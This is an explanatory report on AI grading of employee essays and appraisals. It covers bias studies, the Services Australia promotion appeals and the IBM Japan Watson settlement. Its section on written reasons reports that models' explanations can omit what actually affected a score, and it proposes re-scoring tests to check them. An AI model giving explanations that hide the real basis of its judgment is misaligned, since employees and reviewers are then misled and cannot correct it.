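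### Hobbies, photographs and video backgrounds

In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues at Seoul National University (2025) tested cues that have even less to do with the work. They had models rate invented applicants for three jobs at a fictional technology company. The résumés were mediocre or weak, which left room for other information to affect the ratings. Each model rated an applicant on ten questions, first from the résumé alone and then with an added description of a hobby, a social media picture or a five-second video.

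The hobby descriptions usually had little effect. GPT-4o's total score over the ten questions changed by less than one point for each of the 20 hobbies. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which took 4.7 points off applicants who baked and 3.1 off those who sang. Of the 160 combinations of eight models and 20 hobbies, only 12 met the study's definition of a halo effect.

Pictures affected scores more. LLaVA-OneVision 72B, a freely available model that can process images, added up to 5.7 points for a professional portrait on a rooftop, and GPT-4o added 1.9 for one in an office. In the videos, a café behind the applicant was enough to produce a halo effect in five of seven models.

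The resistance to text is encouraging for employers who want to score documents, but it is partly a result of looking at totals, which hid some effects. More appeared when Kim and colleagues examined groups of questions separately. Ratings of experience and communication were easier to influence than ratings of education, which hardly moved, probably because a résumé states the facts plainly. In an appraisal, a rating of "leadership potential" may therefore be more exposed to stray information than a rating of "submitted the monthly figures on time".

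The definition of a halo effect was also strict. The added information had to change the score, and the amount of irrelevant material in the model's written reasoning had to explain the whole change. A large change could fail this test, as it did when LLaVA-OneVision 72B added 4 points for a studio portrait. The written reasoning also may not reveal what influenced the score. For an employer, the change in the score matters more than whether it meets the definition, and a staff photograph in a personnel file is easy to withhold from the model.

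### Have newer models outgrown these effects?

The best evidence that newer models are less swayed by contextual cues comes from Li, Zhou and Xu, who found that recent models barely showed the halo effect that had been strong in GPT-4. The call-centre results are less clear. GPT-5 mini, set to a low level of reasoning, had a flip rate of 6.3%, compared with 8.5% for the older GPT-4o, and the two were about equally accurate. But GPT-5 mini's improvement score also changed by 11.5 points on average, the most of the 18 models, while GPT-4o's changed by 6.6. Part of this difference may be chance, because the researchers ran the GPT-5 models at a temperature of 1 and the others at 0.

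A model's size may matter as well as its age. Among Amazon's Nova models, the largest had a flip rate of 6.9%, while the three smaller ones had rates between 9.9% and 10.8%. An employer that picks a small model to save money may see more of these effects, even if the model is new. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

Better models will probably be better at ignoring hobbies and the weather, which are irrelevant to the quality of the work. Past ratings, however, help predict how good someone is. Rilke and Sliwka's model was right to use the group average as well as a worker's own results, because its task was to estimate overall performance. A capable model given an essay and its writer's past ratings might similarly produce a good estimate of the writer's ability when the employer wanted a mark for the essay. The prompt should state whether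 the score is for the writer or the essay. If it is for the essay, the employer can leave the ratings out.

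## Writing style, group differences and text written with AI

Even with the name removed, an essay can suggest its writer's first language, culture or schooling through a missing article, a very formal polite phrase or an unfamiliar way of ordering an argument. A model that gives lower marks to prose with these features can disadvantage a group without being given data on who belongs to it.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess, from essays alone, each writer's gender and whether English was the writer's first language. They used 5,592 essays on six topics from a public collection of more than 25,000 by American school students, and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. The model answered "uncertain" about 92% of the time for gender. It nearly always gave a definite answer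 for first language, and about 82% of those answers were right.

Always answering "native" would have been right more often than the 82%, because nine in ten of these students were native speakers. But on the one topic with many non-native writers (374 of 1,498), GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native", so the prose does carry some information about first language.

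### Which differences prove bias

Suppose the company with 200 candidates suspects that its model is unfair to those who write in a second language. It could calculate three figures:

score gap = first-language writers' average mark − second-language writers' average mark

error gap = first-language writers' average error − second-language writers' average error, where error = model's mark − examiners' mark

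style effect = average mark for essays reworded in idiomatic English − average mark for the originals

Suppose the model's marks average 66 for first-language writers and 59 for second-language writers, a score gap of 7 points. Like a gap in pass rates, this does not prove bias by itself. If the examiners' averages for the same essays are 67 and 65, the model's average errors are −1 and −6, and the error gap is 5 points. The model is harsher than the examiners on both groups, but much more so on second-language writers. This is good evidence of bias if the examiners are right, but they may have been too generous to second-language writers or had a milder form of the same bias.

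Now suppose an editor rewords 20 of the second-language essays without changing their arguments, and the model's marks rise by 4 points on average. If the arguments really are unchanged, this shows that wording alone affects the marks, whether or not the examiners' marks are reliable. The effect is bias if the rubric gives no marks for wording. The test doesn't show how common the penalised wording is among the company's real candidates, so the error gap and the style effect complement each other.

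*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) applies the rewording method to job applications. The researchers create candidates with known levels of competence and present each one in several forms, such as bullet points, paragraphs, AI-polished prose and text with layout errors. They can then check whether the model ranks the stronger candidate higher and whether its decision stays the same when the form changes. An employer needs both checks, because a model that gave everyone the same mark would pass the second.

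### Student essays and human marks

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the essays from 1 to 6 and compared its scores with those of trained human raters. Among students whose first language the model had guessed correctly, the average size of the error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the rest, it was 0.04 points smaller.

This gap is in the size of the errors, and Yang and colleagues do not say whether the non-native writers' marks were too high or too low. The result also does not prove that recognising a writer as non-native caused the larger errors. The model guessed and scored in separate sessions, so its guess could not influence the mark directly. The essays it recognised probably had more features of second-language English. Those features may have affected the mark, or the essays may have been harder to score. The sample is also unbalanced,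 since two-thirds of its 561 non-native writers wrote on the same topic. Differences between male and female students were close to zero.

A similar comparison found little bias. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o about 5,200 essays by American students, along with a rubric and, for each score, a sample essay and the percentage of essays that had received that score. GPT-4o's scores were 0.34 standard deviations lower for English learners than for other students, and 0.38 lower for poorer students than for better-off ones. The gap between Black and Asian students was 0.71. Human raters' scores showed similar patterns, and the model's average for each group was fairly close to the human average.

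Burleigh and colleagues treat differences below 0.5 standard deviations as too small to matter. That threshold may be reasonable for classroom feedback, but it is too high for a promotion examination. If 40% of other candidates pass, only about 28% of a group whose marks average 0.34 standard deviations lower will pass, assuming that both groups' marks follow bell curves with the same spread. The closeness to the human marks is therefore the more reassuring result, though the human marks may themselves have been unfair, even though the raters had been trained to avoid bias.

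### The same answer in different English

The most direct evidence that style affects marks comes from Jadhav, Danve and Shaw's *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote a good answer to each of 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer in three ways, with grammar errors, in informal language and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, which produced 180 altered versions. In the informal version of one algebra answer, the writer divides by 2 "and boom x = 4".

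Two freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, graded the original and altered answers from 1 to 10. Both models took points off the essays even though the prompt told them to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
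| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

The deductions were also consistent. Llama's penalty for informal language varied so little that nearly every essay must have lost about two points. In mathematics and programming, the models deducted little or nothing. The one clear exception was Qwen, which deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. In a promotion examination, a question about calculating operating profit is therefore probably less prone to this problem than one about how a manager can help older subordinates.

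The experiment has weaknesses. Slang can make an argument less clear, though not an equation, so some of the points may have been lost for content. The researchers imitated non-native phrasing, but real second-language writers differ widely. Every prompt told the models to ignore style, so Jadhav and colleagues can show that the instruction did not remove the penalty, but not whether it reduced it. Both models are also much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

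Even a smaller penalty could considerably lower a group's pass rate. In the company's first examination, 20 of the 50 second-language candidates passed. If their marks were distributed like those of the other successful candidates, seven or eight of them scored between 70 and 74. Deducting 5 points out of 100 for non-native phrasing would fail all of those and cut the group's pass rate from 40% to about 25%.

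The older experiment by Hackl and colleagues, described earlier, found no such penalty in GPT-4's content ratings. The results may differ because GPT-4 rated content and style separately, while Jadhav and colleagues' models gave a single score. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly, but an employer could do so easily.

### Interviews in India and Britain

A score gap between groups can look like stronger evidence of bias than it is when nobody has compared the scores with expert marks. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded practice job interviews and had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash score the transcripts, 99 from India and 95 from Britain. Before scoring, they replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. On scales from 1 to 5 for hireability, general impression and storytelling, the Indian transcripts had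 median scores between 2 and 2.75, and the British ones between 2.75 and 3.25. For self-promotion, only GPT-4o's scores showed a clear gap.

The researchers then adjusted for sentence length, vocabulary variety, readability, and hedging or assertive words. British interviewees still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models favour Western ways of speaking.

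The two groups also differed in ways that affect interviews. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university. The British participants all spoke English as their first language, and half were 30 or older. Some of the questions were about work experience and leadership, and older people usually have more to say about these. The gap was largest for storytelling, where this experience would probably help most. These differences would produce much the same figures even without a bias against Indian English, though such a bias may well exist.

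The researchers also took 50 of the Indian transcripts and changed only the speaker's name, to suggest a different gender, caste or region. This had no robust effect on GPT-4o's scores. An employer that tested only name changes might conclude that its system was fair, even if the model penalised some staff for how they express themselves.

### Names, gender and ethnicity

Tests with names and labels have given mixed results. In the call-centre experiment, changing a name altered fewer answers than changing the earlier coaching notes. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, tested promotion decisions directly. In one scenario, models read managers' evaluations of two employees and chose which to promote. In 11 others, they chose who would receive some other benefit, such as a university place or a loan.

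Each of 20 models was given every pair of documents twice, with the man's and the woman's details swapped the second time. A model that ignored gender would choose women half the time. The models chose them in 56.4% of cases, so in at least one pair in eight they chose the woman whichever document had her details. Women had a clear advantage in promotion and every other scenario except the two medical ones. When being chosen was harmful, as in layoffs, the models picked men slightly more often (51.3%). The effects of ethnicity were tiny or absent.

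The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as gender, since the models chose whoever came first in 57.2% of the beneficial scenarios. Rozado also notes that in an earlier study the preference for women did not appear when models assessed one candidate at a time, as they would when marking essays. Language models wrote all the documents in his experiments, and the identity details appeared only in a header. The experiments therefore show almost no ethnic bias in response to labels, but they provide little evidence about how models respond to differences in how people of various backgrounds write.

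Other studies report mixed effects. An and colleagues (2025), writing for VoxDev, describe an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Prestige over merit* (2025) tested models as reviewers of research papers and found that the effects of gender and race were mostly indistinguishable from zero, but recommended rejections rose from 6.7% to 7.2% for papers from less prestigious institutions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied hiring decisions by 29 models across 177 occupations. They found that alignment, the training that adapts a model to human instructions and preferences, increases the weight given to race, gender and disability.

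With results this varied, an employer can't assume that a model will favour or disadvantage a particular group.

### Recommended pay and bonuses

The direction of the gender effect also seems to depend on which decision the model is used for. In *KI bei Lohnentscheiden* (2026), a commentary in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, the consultant Katja Unkel warns that both managers and AI can disadvantage women and Black employees in bonuses and pay. She cites work by the MIT professor Emilio Castilla, who tested managers and later a thousand AI agents.

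In the human experiment, as reported by Quartz, Castilla and the sociologist Stephen Benard asked 445 people with management experience to read performance reviews and divide a bonus pool. Two of the employees, Michael and Patricia, had equally good records. Participants whose description of the company stressed that only performance determined pay gave Michael $46 more than Patricia, while those whose description did not mention fairness gave Patricia $51 more than Michael. Castilla's explanation is that people check their own judgment less when they believe a system is fair. If he is right, managers who believe that a model is objective may also check its recommendations less, though the experiment did not involve AI.

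Language models have also favored men when recommending pay. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), models suggested salaries for job candidates who differed only in gender. When the prompt stated the gender, the suggested salary was $2,408 higher for men on average, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age. A second experiment, in which only the name indicated gender, also found higher suggested salaries for men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested mostly older models on matched résumés, found that all except GPT-4 and Gemini set lower pay for women. None of the prompts meant to reduce the bias worked consistently across models.

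These results do not necessarily contradict Rozado's. A model that picks a candidate for promotion is judging merit, while a model that suggests a salary may be predicting what the market pays, and its training text reflects a world in which men often earn more. Both studies concern job candidates rather than existing staff, but a manager who asks a chatbot to suggest a raise is asking a similar question. The chatbot's pay suggestions may be unfair even if its performance ratings are fair.

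### When good writing is part of the job

Whether style is relevant to a grade depends on the job, although the discussion so far has treated it as irrelevant. Style is part of the work for a press officer or someone who drafts contracts, and an employer may reasonably give marks for it. Idiomatic English matters much less for a maintenance supervisor, whose reports only have to be clear and correct.

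Most jobs are somewhere in between, and "good writing" covers several things. "We finished the audit in last week" contains an error, but no reader will misunderstand it. A safety notice that doesn't make clear whether a valve should be open or closed is dangerous even if its grammar is flawless. A rubric can give marks for clarity without penalising every sign that the writer is using a second language. The Yokohama criteria list structure, clarity and spelling mistakes separately, but the markers then combine all the criteria into one rating.

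A separate mark for language makes the employer's choice visible, but the model may still count language twice. Suppose the content of a promotion essay is worth 80% of the total and language 20%. One candidate deserves 76 for content and 50 for language:

0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 50 = 70.8

She passes with a cut-off of 70. If awkward phrasing also lowers the model's content mark from 76 to 71, her total falls to 66.8 and she fails. The rubric already accounts for her English, so the second deduction is unfair even if the job requires good writing.

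The employer also needs to justify the 20%. It could look at what people in the higher post write, for whom, and whether a colleague or a program corrects it first. A heavy penalty for missing articles measures something that hardly affects the work if every report goes through an editor, but it may be fair to test unaided writing if the manager has to answer angry customers within minutes. Even a relevant criterion can lower one group's pass rate, which is a reason to give it no more weight than the job requires.

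### Do models prefer text written by models?

Employees can now remove many signs of their background from their work by having a chatbot rewrite it. This may also give them an undeserved advantage if the model grading the work shows self-preference, a tendency to give its own text higher marks than equally good text from elsewhere. Self-preference could arise because a model writes the kind of prose its training made most likely, and may then rate familiar patterns more highly.

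Recent evidence from hiring suggests that the choice of writing tool matters. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference does not depend on the quality of the candidate. *Automatisiertes Hiring* (2026), a German trade magazine article, describes a working paper, possibly the same research, in which identical candidates' chances of being hired differed by up to 42 percentage points depending on which AI style their application used. That figure is a maximum, and the typical difference may be much smaller. A preference for certain models' prose is broader than self-preference, since a rater might favour a competitor's style over its own.

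A test of commercial products had a similar result, but it is harder to interpret. For *Humanless Resources* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International investigated two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. It created ten identical advertisements for a technologist and sent the same CV to each, then did the same for a legal officer. It repeated the procedure with CVs written by ChatGPT, which scored higher on both platforms even though they left out the names of employers and universities that the human-written CVs included.

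However, ChatGPT had based its CVs on the wording of the job advertisements. The platforms may have given higher scores for the matching vocabulary, and a person who copied the same phrases might have done just as well. Identical CVs also received different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Privacy International therefore shows that a generic text can score higher than a more informative one, but not that AI authorship was the cause.

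An employee could paste the company's list of leadership competencies into a chatbot and ask for a self-assessment that covers each one. If the model grading it rewards phrases that match the list, this employee may outscore a colleague who describes in her own words how she rescued a late project.

### Whose thinking does the score measure?

AI help also weakens the link between a text and its author's ability, even when the rater is completely fair. Before chatbots, a clear analysis was decent evidence that its author understood the problem. Suppose 30 of 100 employees understand a problem well, and without AI help 80% of them and 20% of the others write a clear report about it. That makes 24 clear reports from people who understand the problem well and 14 from people who don't, so about 63% of the clear reports come from people who understand it well.

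Now suppose everyone uses a chatbot, and the share who write clear reports rises to 90% of the 30 employees who understand the problem and 80% of the 70 who don't. The first group then writes 27 clear reports and the second writes 56. Only about 33% of clear reports now come from people who understand the problem, barely more than the 30% a manager would expect from picking employees at random. The numbers are invented, but whatever the exact figures, a manager can learn less about an author from a good text when a tool gives more help to those who understand least.

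A manager has some advantages over a model in judging whether an employee used AI to write a report. She may know how he usually writes or have heard him struggle with the same subject in a meeting, and she can ask him to explain a figure. A model given only the finished report can assess only the text. But the manager's impression can be wrong, and she might suspect a quiet employee of using AI simply because his report is better than she expected.

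The employer may not need to object to the help. If staff will use the same tools in the higher post, a report written with AI may be a fair sample of their future work. The employer would then need to assess whether they asked the right question, noticed the chatbot's mistakes and took responsibility for the result. The finished text shows little of this, but a record of the drafts or a short conversation might show more.

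Managers also use AI. About a third of those in the Headway survey had used it to write feedback or prepare reviews. Where software scores those reviews, as the US Army's algorithm scores officers' evaluations, an employee's result could depend on which chatbot the manager uses, which the employee can't control.

### Who gains from AI help

If everyone has the same chatbot and can use it well, second-language writers may gain the most. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, non-native phrasing lowered an essay's score by 0.9 to 1.35 points out of 10, and a chatbot could remove most of that phrasing in seconds. The gain would be fair where the rubric gives no marks for style, since it would only cancel an unjustified deduction, but less clearly fair where the job requires people to write without help.

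Employees rarely have equal access to AI tools. Office staff may have a company licence while warehouse or field staff share a computer. People who handle confidential files may not be allowed to paste them into a chatbot. An employee who pays for a better model at home may have an advantage over one who can't afford it, and if raters favour certain models' prose, even two employees with equally good tools could get different marks. An unenforced ban adds to the unfairness because it puts employees who obey it at a disadvantage.

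Employees also differ in how well they use AI tools. A strong writer can notice and correct places where a chatbot has oversimplified an argument or invented a detail, while a weaker writer may submit the text unchanged. For some staff, AI would then remove the surface errors that once lost them marks but add mistakes that are harder to notice. Whether the gap in marks between strong and weak writers narrows or widens depends on whether the rater detects these new mistakes.

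A supervised examination without AI avoids unequal access but brings back the penalty for non-native phrasing. It also tests people without a tool they may use every day at work. The company could instead give all 200 candidates the same chatbot in the examination room and the same time to practise with it beforehand. That would equalise access, though not skill, and the examiners would have to decide whether the higher post requires skill with the chatbot.

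## Fair procedure: reasons, human review and appeal

Procedural fairness requires notice, reasons and someone with the authority to correct mistakes. A grading procedure that lacks all three is unfair even if the score is correct.

Suppose a model gives a candidate for promotion 68, two points below the cut-off, and the score is accurate: two careful examiners would also have given 68. But the company told nobody that a model would mark the essays, the result letter contains only the number, and the personnel department answers her questions by saying that all marks are final. She cannot know that 68 is right, and although she is the person most likely to notice an error, she has no way to check or challenge the mark. If the company had shown her the text the model received, for example, she would have seen at once whether the transcription software had dropped her last paragraph.

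An employer might object, correctly, that human examiners often give no reasons either. Most of the people who marked the trainee principals' plans in Taiwan gave a score without comment. A model can write a page of reasons for every essay at almost no cost, so it could improve on human practice if those reasons were trustworthy.

### Is the written explanation the real reason?

A reason for a score can be what justifies it or what caused it. Suppose a model gives an essay a score of 68 and explains that the essay never says who would carry out the plan. An examiner can check whether that is true and whether the rubric counts it as a fault. If both are true, the criticism justifies a deduction, even if it had no effect on the model's score.

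The cause of a score matters when something outside the rubric affected it, as non-native phrasing did in the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues. If the explanation mentions only the incomplete plan, the candidate will appeal about the plan and never learn that she lost the promotion because of her English.

The earlier results from Guo and from Kim and colleagues show that what a model writes before scoring can affect the score, but its written reasoning can leave out part of what influenced the score.

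An employer can test a model's explanation of a score by revising the work and having the model score it again. If the stated reason for lost marks is that a plan doesn't name who would carry it out, the employer could add a sentence with that information, change nothing else, and have the model score both versions 20 times each. If the average rises from 68 to 71, the omission probably did affect the score. The employer could then correct only the non-native phrasing in the original and have that version scored 20 times. If its average is 4 points above the original's, the phrasing affected the score even though it was not in the explanation. The test takes 60 scorings, which is practical for an appeal.

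Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, told a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that AI should not be used for a decision if it can't provide reasons, Dudley-Nicholson reports in *An AI cop could help keep tech in check, inquiry hears*. That rule is too easy for a language model to satisfy, because the model can always produce something that reads like a reason. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, the Australian Taxation Office told the same inquiry that people have generally become less able to explain AI's results as the technology has grown more powerful, and concluded that human oversight had become more important. A better rule for employees would require a person to check the stated reasons against the employee's work.

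### Services Australia's bulk selection round

An Australian case shows what an appeal can reveal when an employer has used AI to help choose whom to promote. The main source is the *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) of the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official who reviews employment decisions in the Australian Public Service.

In December 2020, Services Australia, a government agency with more than 34,000 employees, advertised various jobs at two grades just below the executive levels. About 18,000 people applied. To fill posts faster and use less staff time, the agency outsourced the selection to a recruitment firm and tried a new online process. Candidates took a series of assessments, which included psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers, and no panel screened the applications or interviewed anyone. Candidates had to reach a benchmark in each assessment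 to continue to the next, and their rating in the last one determined whether they entered a pool of suitable candidates.

From August 2021, Services Australia promoted 747 public servants from these pools. Public servants who had applied for the same jobs could ask the Commissioner for a review, and she received 279 applications. Committees of three independent members reviewed 115 of the promotions and overturned 11 (9.6%). They overturned only one of the other 154 promotions they reviewed across the public service that year (about 0.6%), which was close to the previous year's rate.

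The committees compared people using the job description, referees' reports, the selection records and a statement from each candidate, and they could also hold interviews. They did not examine the software. A committee can overturn a promotion only if someone who took part in the review has shown more merit than the person promoted. So in 11 cases the process had chosen a weaker candidate over a stronger one. The Commissioner concluded that the process "was not always meeting its key objective" of finding the best people.

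The true number of mistakes could be much higher than 11, because nobody reviewed the other 632 promotions, and applicants from outside the public service had no right to a review. But the error rate among those 632 may well be below 9.6%, since people with a strong case are more likely to complain.

### Which part was AI?

The Commissioner describes the techniques as "AI-assisted and automated" but does not specify which assessments used AI. A computer can score a multiple-choice test from an answer key without AI, but it would need AI to score a video answer. The annual report also does not attribute any of the 11 mistakes to AI, so it would be wrong to cite the case as 11 errors by an algorithm.

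The design could have caused such mistakes with any kind of rater. If each of four assessments independently eliminates 10% of the good candidates by mistake, only about 66% of them get through all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An excellent result in one assessment also can't make up for a narrow failure in another. The Commissioner discussed the design of the whole process with Services Australia, including how well each technique measured the qualities the jobs required and how the agency judged overall suitability. The agency then reviewed its procedures and changed them for future rounds.

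Appeals created new work that offset some of the work Services Australia had saved. The Commissioner's team for promotion reviews had two people, and the agency paid for two more positions for six months to help with the backlog.

### The guidance that followed

The Commissioner sponsored a research project on AI in recruitment, which led to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Guidance material for using AI-assisted and automated technologies in public sector recruitment* (2022). Fifteen of the 66 agencies surveyed had used such tools in the previous 12 months. Most agencies that had given them up said the main reason was that the tools had not worked as intended.

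The guidance makes agencies responsible for the results even when a contractor runs the selection. It advises them not to reject people because of a single AI-assisted assessment, as can happen when candidates must meet a benchmark at every step. It also recommends running a new tool alongside the old method at first. If Services Australia had done this with a few hundred applications, it might have noticed before promoting anyone that the new process was eliminating strong candidates.

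The agency's later tools involved more human work. Services Australia's *Consideration of Recruitment Tools, Vervoe and CriteriaCorp* (2024) records that staff asked an internal ethics committee to approve two of them in August 2024. With Vervoe, staff write the questions, then score answers until the software has learned to score as they do. They then check a sample, such as the 20 highest-rated answers, the 20 lowest and some from the middle. CriteriaCorp's video tool only records the interviews, and a panel assesses them. In a self-assessment of the same tools, Services Australia (2025) stated that candidates could not opt out and that it provided information about review and appeal rights on request. Candidates who don't know to ask may therefore never learn of those rights.

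The Australian Public Service Commission's *Principles for agency use of AI in Recruitment* (2026), which agencies must follow, go further. They require job advertisements to state which AI tools an agency will use, when and how. AI must not make the final decision. If AI helps with shortlisting, the selection panel should moderate the results or review a random sample of applications. A random sample can show whether the tool works well in general, but it doesn't protect people whose applications aren't in it. It can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of applications, a random sample of 60 will contain no example of it about 55% of the time.

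### The union's account

The Community and Public Sector Union has made a more specific accusation than the Commissioner. Its deputy secretary, Rebecca Fawcett, told the inquiry in 2024 that Services Australia workers with a proven record had missed out on promotion or permanent jobs because their video or written application "failed to use language that the algorithm was searching for". The Canberra Times' *Public Sector AI Hiring Practices Under Scrutiny in the Australian Public Service* (2024) links her remark to the 2020 selection round, but the Commissioner's annual report contains no such finding.

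Services Australia told the newspaper that it did not use AI-assisted tools to screen résumés or assess video interviews, but that statement describes its practice in 2024 and doesn't establish what happened in 2020. The agency also says in its own paper that Vervoe does not look for keywords. But software that learns from marked answers can reward particular wording without being given a list of words, as the US Army's algorithm probably did when it left out military intelligence officers. The union's explanation is therefore plausible but unproven.

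### The IBM Japan dispute

In the Australian case, employees could get a fresh decision without finding out how the software worked. Employees of IBM Japan spent more than four years trying to find out what information their managers received from an AI tool.

In August 2019, IBM Japan announced that it had introduced its Watson AI into pay reviews. JMITU, a union with members at the company, asked which factors the AI considered and what it proposed to managers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2022), the union also asked what data the AI had learned from. IBM Japan refused to answer, saying that this information was not meant for disclosure and that Watson was merely a support tool for managers.

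In April 2020, the union complained to Tokyo's labour relations commission that the company was not bargaining in good faith. The union's lawyer warned of loss of privacy, discrimination, assessments that nobody could understand, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and disregard evidence against it. IBM Japan (2022) replied that the AI was a supplementary tool that collected data for evaluators, that videos on the company intranet explained its use, and that its information did "not lead straight to salary adjustments".

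That reply doesn't answer the union's question. The AI's proposal may still influence a manager who sees it before deciding on a raise, and an employee who can't see the proposal can't point out that it relies on, say, an outdated skills record.

The two sides settled on 1 August 2024. The union sets out the terms in *AI不当労働行為事件勝利和解* (JMITU, 2024):

- IBM Japan discloses the titles of all the factors that the AI considers in pay reviews.
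- It explains how these factors relate to the criteria in its pay rules.
- If the union questions a member's assessment and gives specific grounds, such as no raise, a pay cut or a low rating, the company discloses as much of the AI's proposal as is needed to resolve the question.
- If further doubts arise about how the AI assesses pay, the company discusses them with the union in good faith.

According to an excerpt published by JMITU, the settlement also requires the company to explain the AI's proposal sincerely and specifically. A representative of IBM Japan confirmed the settlement but would not explain what had led to it, according to HRD's *'Remarkable': IBM Japan ordered to disclose AI's role in personnel evaluation*. The headline is misleading because the commission did not order the disclosure. It never ruled on whether the company's refusal had been lawful, so other unions can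 use the settlement as a model agreement but not as a precedent.

The third term is probably the most useful to an individual, since it covers the AI's proposal in her own case. The first requires disclosure of only the factors' titles, so an employee who learns that "skills" is one of them still doesn't know how much it counts or whether her record is correct. The terms also work through the union, which leaves non-members with less help. JMITU says that ensuring the AI's assessments are valid and fair is a task for the future.

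### What carries over to language models

The procedural problems in these cases also apply to current language models, because they depend on what the employer tells people and who can change the result. The cases provide no evidence about how accurately a current model would score an essay, since neither system was a modern language model.

Disclosure would have to take a different form for a language model, however, because any phrase in a report might affect the score. The company can't print a list of factors, as it could for a tool that works from fixed data fields. The closest equivalent is the complete prompt, including the rubric, any contextual cues and the text the model received, along with the model's name, version and full reply. An employee could then see, for instance, that the prompt included last year's rating above her report. In a promotion examination, the company could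 publish the rubric in advance and release the rest after marking.

### What employees regard as fair

Employees often object that context is missing. LaViers (2021) notes earlier research in which employees worried that AI would judge their performance without considering its context. In the Australian union's 2024 survey, a Services Australia employee similarly complained that staff with more than 20 years' experience could not get through the selection process.

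That survey covered about 1,800 public servants, of whom 85% were concerned about AI in recruitment and promotion decisions. Among the 640 who worked for Services Australia, about a third had been through a selection process that included AI, and two-thirds of those, about 137 people, reported problems with it. Distrust was widespread among respondents, but these figures don't establish that AI caused the problems, because the newspaper gives no comparable figure for selection without AI, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

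Some distrust comes from not knowing what the software does. Services Australia's staff warned the ethics committee that candidates might assume AI was judging them when the software was only recording their videos, or that no people were involved in the machine-learning scoring. Clear notice could correct both impressions. But an employer should not treat employees' acceptance as proof of fairness. A fluent explanation might persuade an employee to accept a score even when it doesn't give the real reason for the score, and employees who score well have little reason to ask how the model graded them.

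### Do managers correct the scores?

IBM Japan, Services Australia and many other employers answer concerns about AI by pointing out that people make the decisions. This protects staff only if those people correct the AI's mistakes, and do so consistently from one employee to the next.

UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each manager evaluated an imaginary employee and could use an algorithm's rating of the employee's customer relationships, which the researchers randomly set high or low. About 60% of managers used the rating when it was high, compared with 42% when it was low. Their reluctance to use low ratings was linked to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not to a belief that the algorithm was technically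 flawed.

Suppose an algorithm wrongly gives 100 employees a high rating and another 100 a low one. If managers behaved as they did in the experiment, 60 of the undeserved high ratings would stand, but only 42 of the undeserved low ones. Where promotions are limited, each employee who keeps an undeserved high rating may take a place from a better colleague, although one could defend closer scrutiny of low ratings because they do more harm. Managers who correct low ratings to stay on good terms with employees may also do little to protect those they hardly know.

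Some managers in the experiment could adjust the algorithm's final score, but this made them no more willing to use a low rating. Among those who could instead change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, 63% used the low rating, so the gap disappeared. These managers also felt they understood the algorithm better.

Using the algorithm more is an improvement only if its ratings are right, and the experiment did not test that. Letting managers choose the weights also allows a manager to give more weight to whatever a favourite does well, and two employees with identical feedback could then get different scores. An employer could avoid this by having managers agree on one set of weights before they see any results.

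Many managers in the experiment set the algorithm aside even when its rating was high, so the experiment doesn't show blind deference. Deference is still a risk when a reviewer has no personal stake in the result, such as an examiner with 200 anonymous essays to mark. Suppose an examiner would give an essay 72, but first sees that the model gave it 61. If the model's score had as strong an effect as last year's rating did in the experiment by Cantarelli and colleagues, the examiner's mark would be about 4 points lower than if the model had also given 72. The candidate would get 68 and fail, and the file would still show that a human had reviewed the score.

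### What a reviewer needs

The simplest way to keep the model's mark from influencing the examiner is for the examiner to record a mark before seeing it. If the two marks differ by more than 5 points, or fall on different sides of the cut-off, a second examiner can read the essay without seeing either. Marking independently also makes agreement better evidence that both marks are right, because an examiner who has already seen the model's mark may agree with it only because of anchoring.

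The reviewer must have the work itself, because a manager who reads only the model's summary of a report can't notice what the summary left out. In an annual appraisal, even the full report may omit circumstances such as lost invoices or a week spent training a colleague, so the reviewer also needs the employee's own account. The Australian committees accepted a written statement from each candidate, including evidence the original selection had not considered.

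Reading takes time, which many employers hope to save. At 12 minutes an essay, one examiner needs 40 hours for the company's 200 candidates. If the company allows two minutes each, the examiner will finish in less than seven hours but can do little more than skim the essays and approve the scores. The company could compromise by reviewing only the essays that the model places between 65 and 74. If the model's marks were distributed like the examiners', that would be 60 essays and 12 hours of work. But a candidate who deserved 76 and got 62 would have no human reader unless she appealed.

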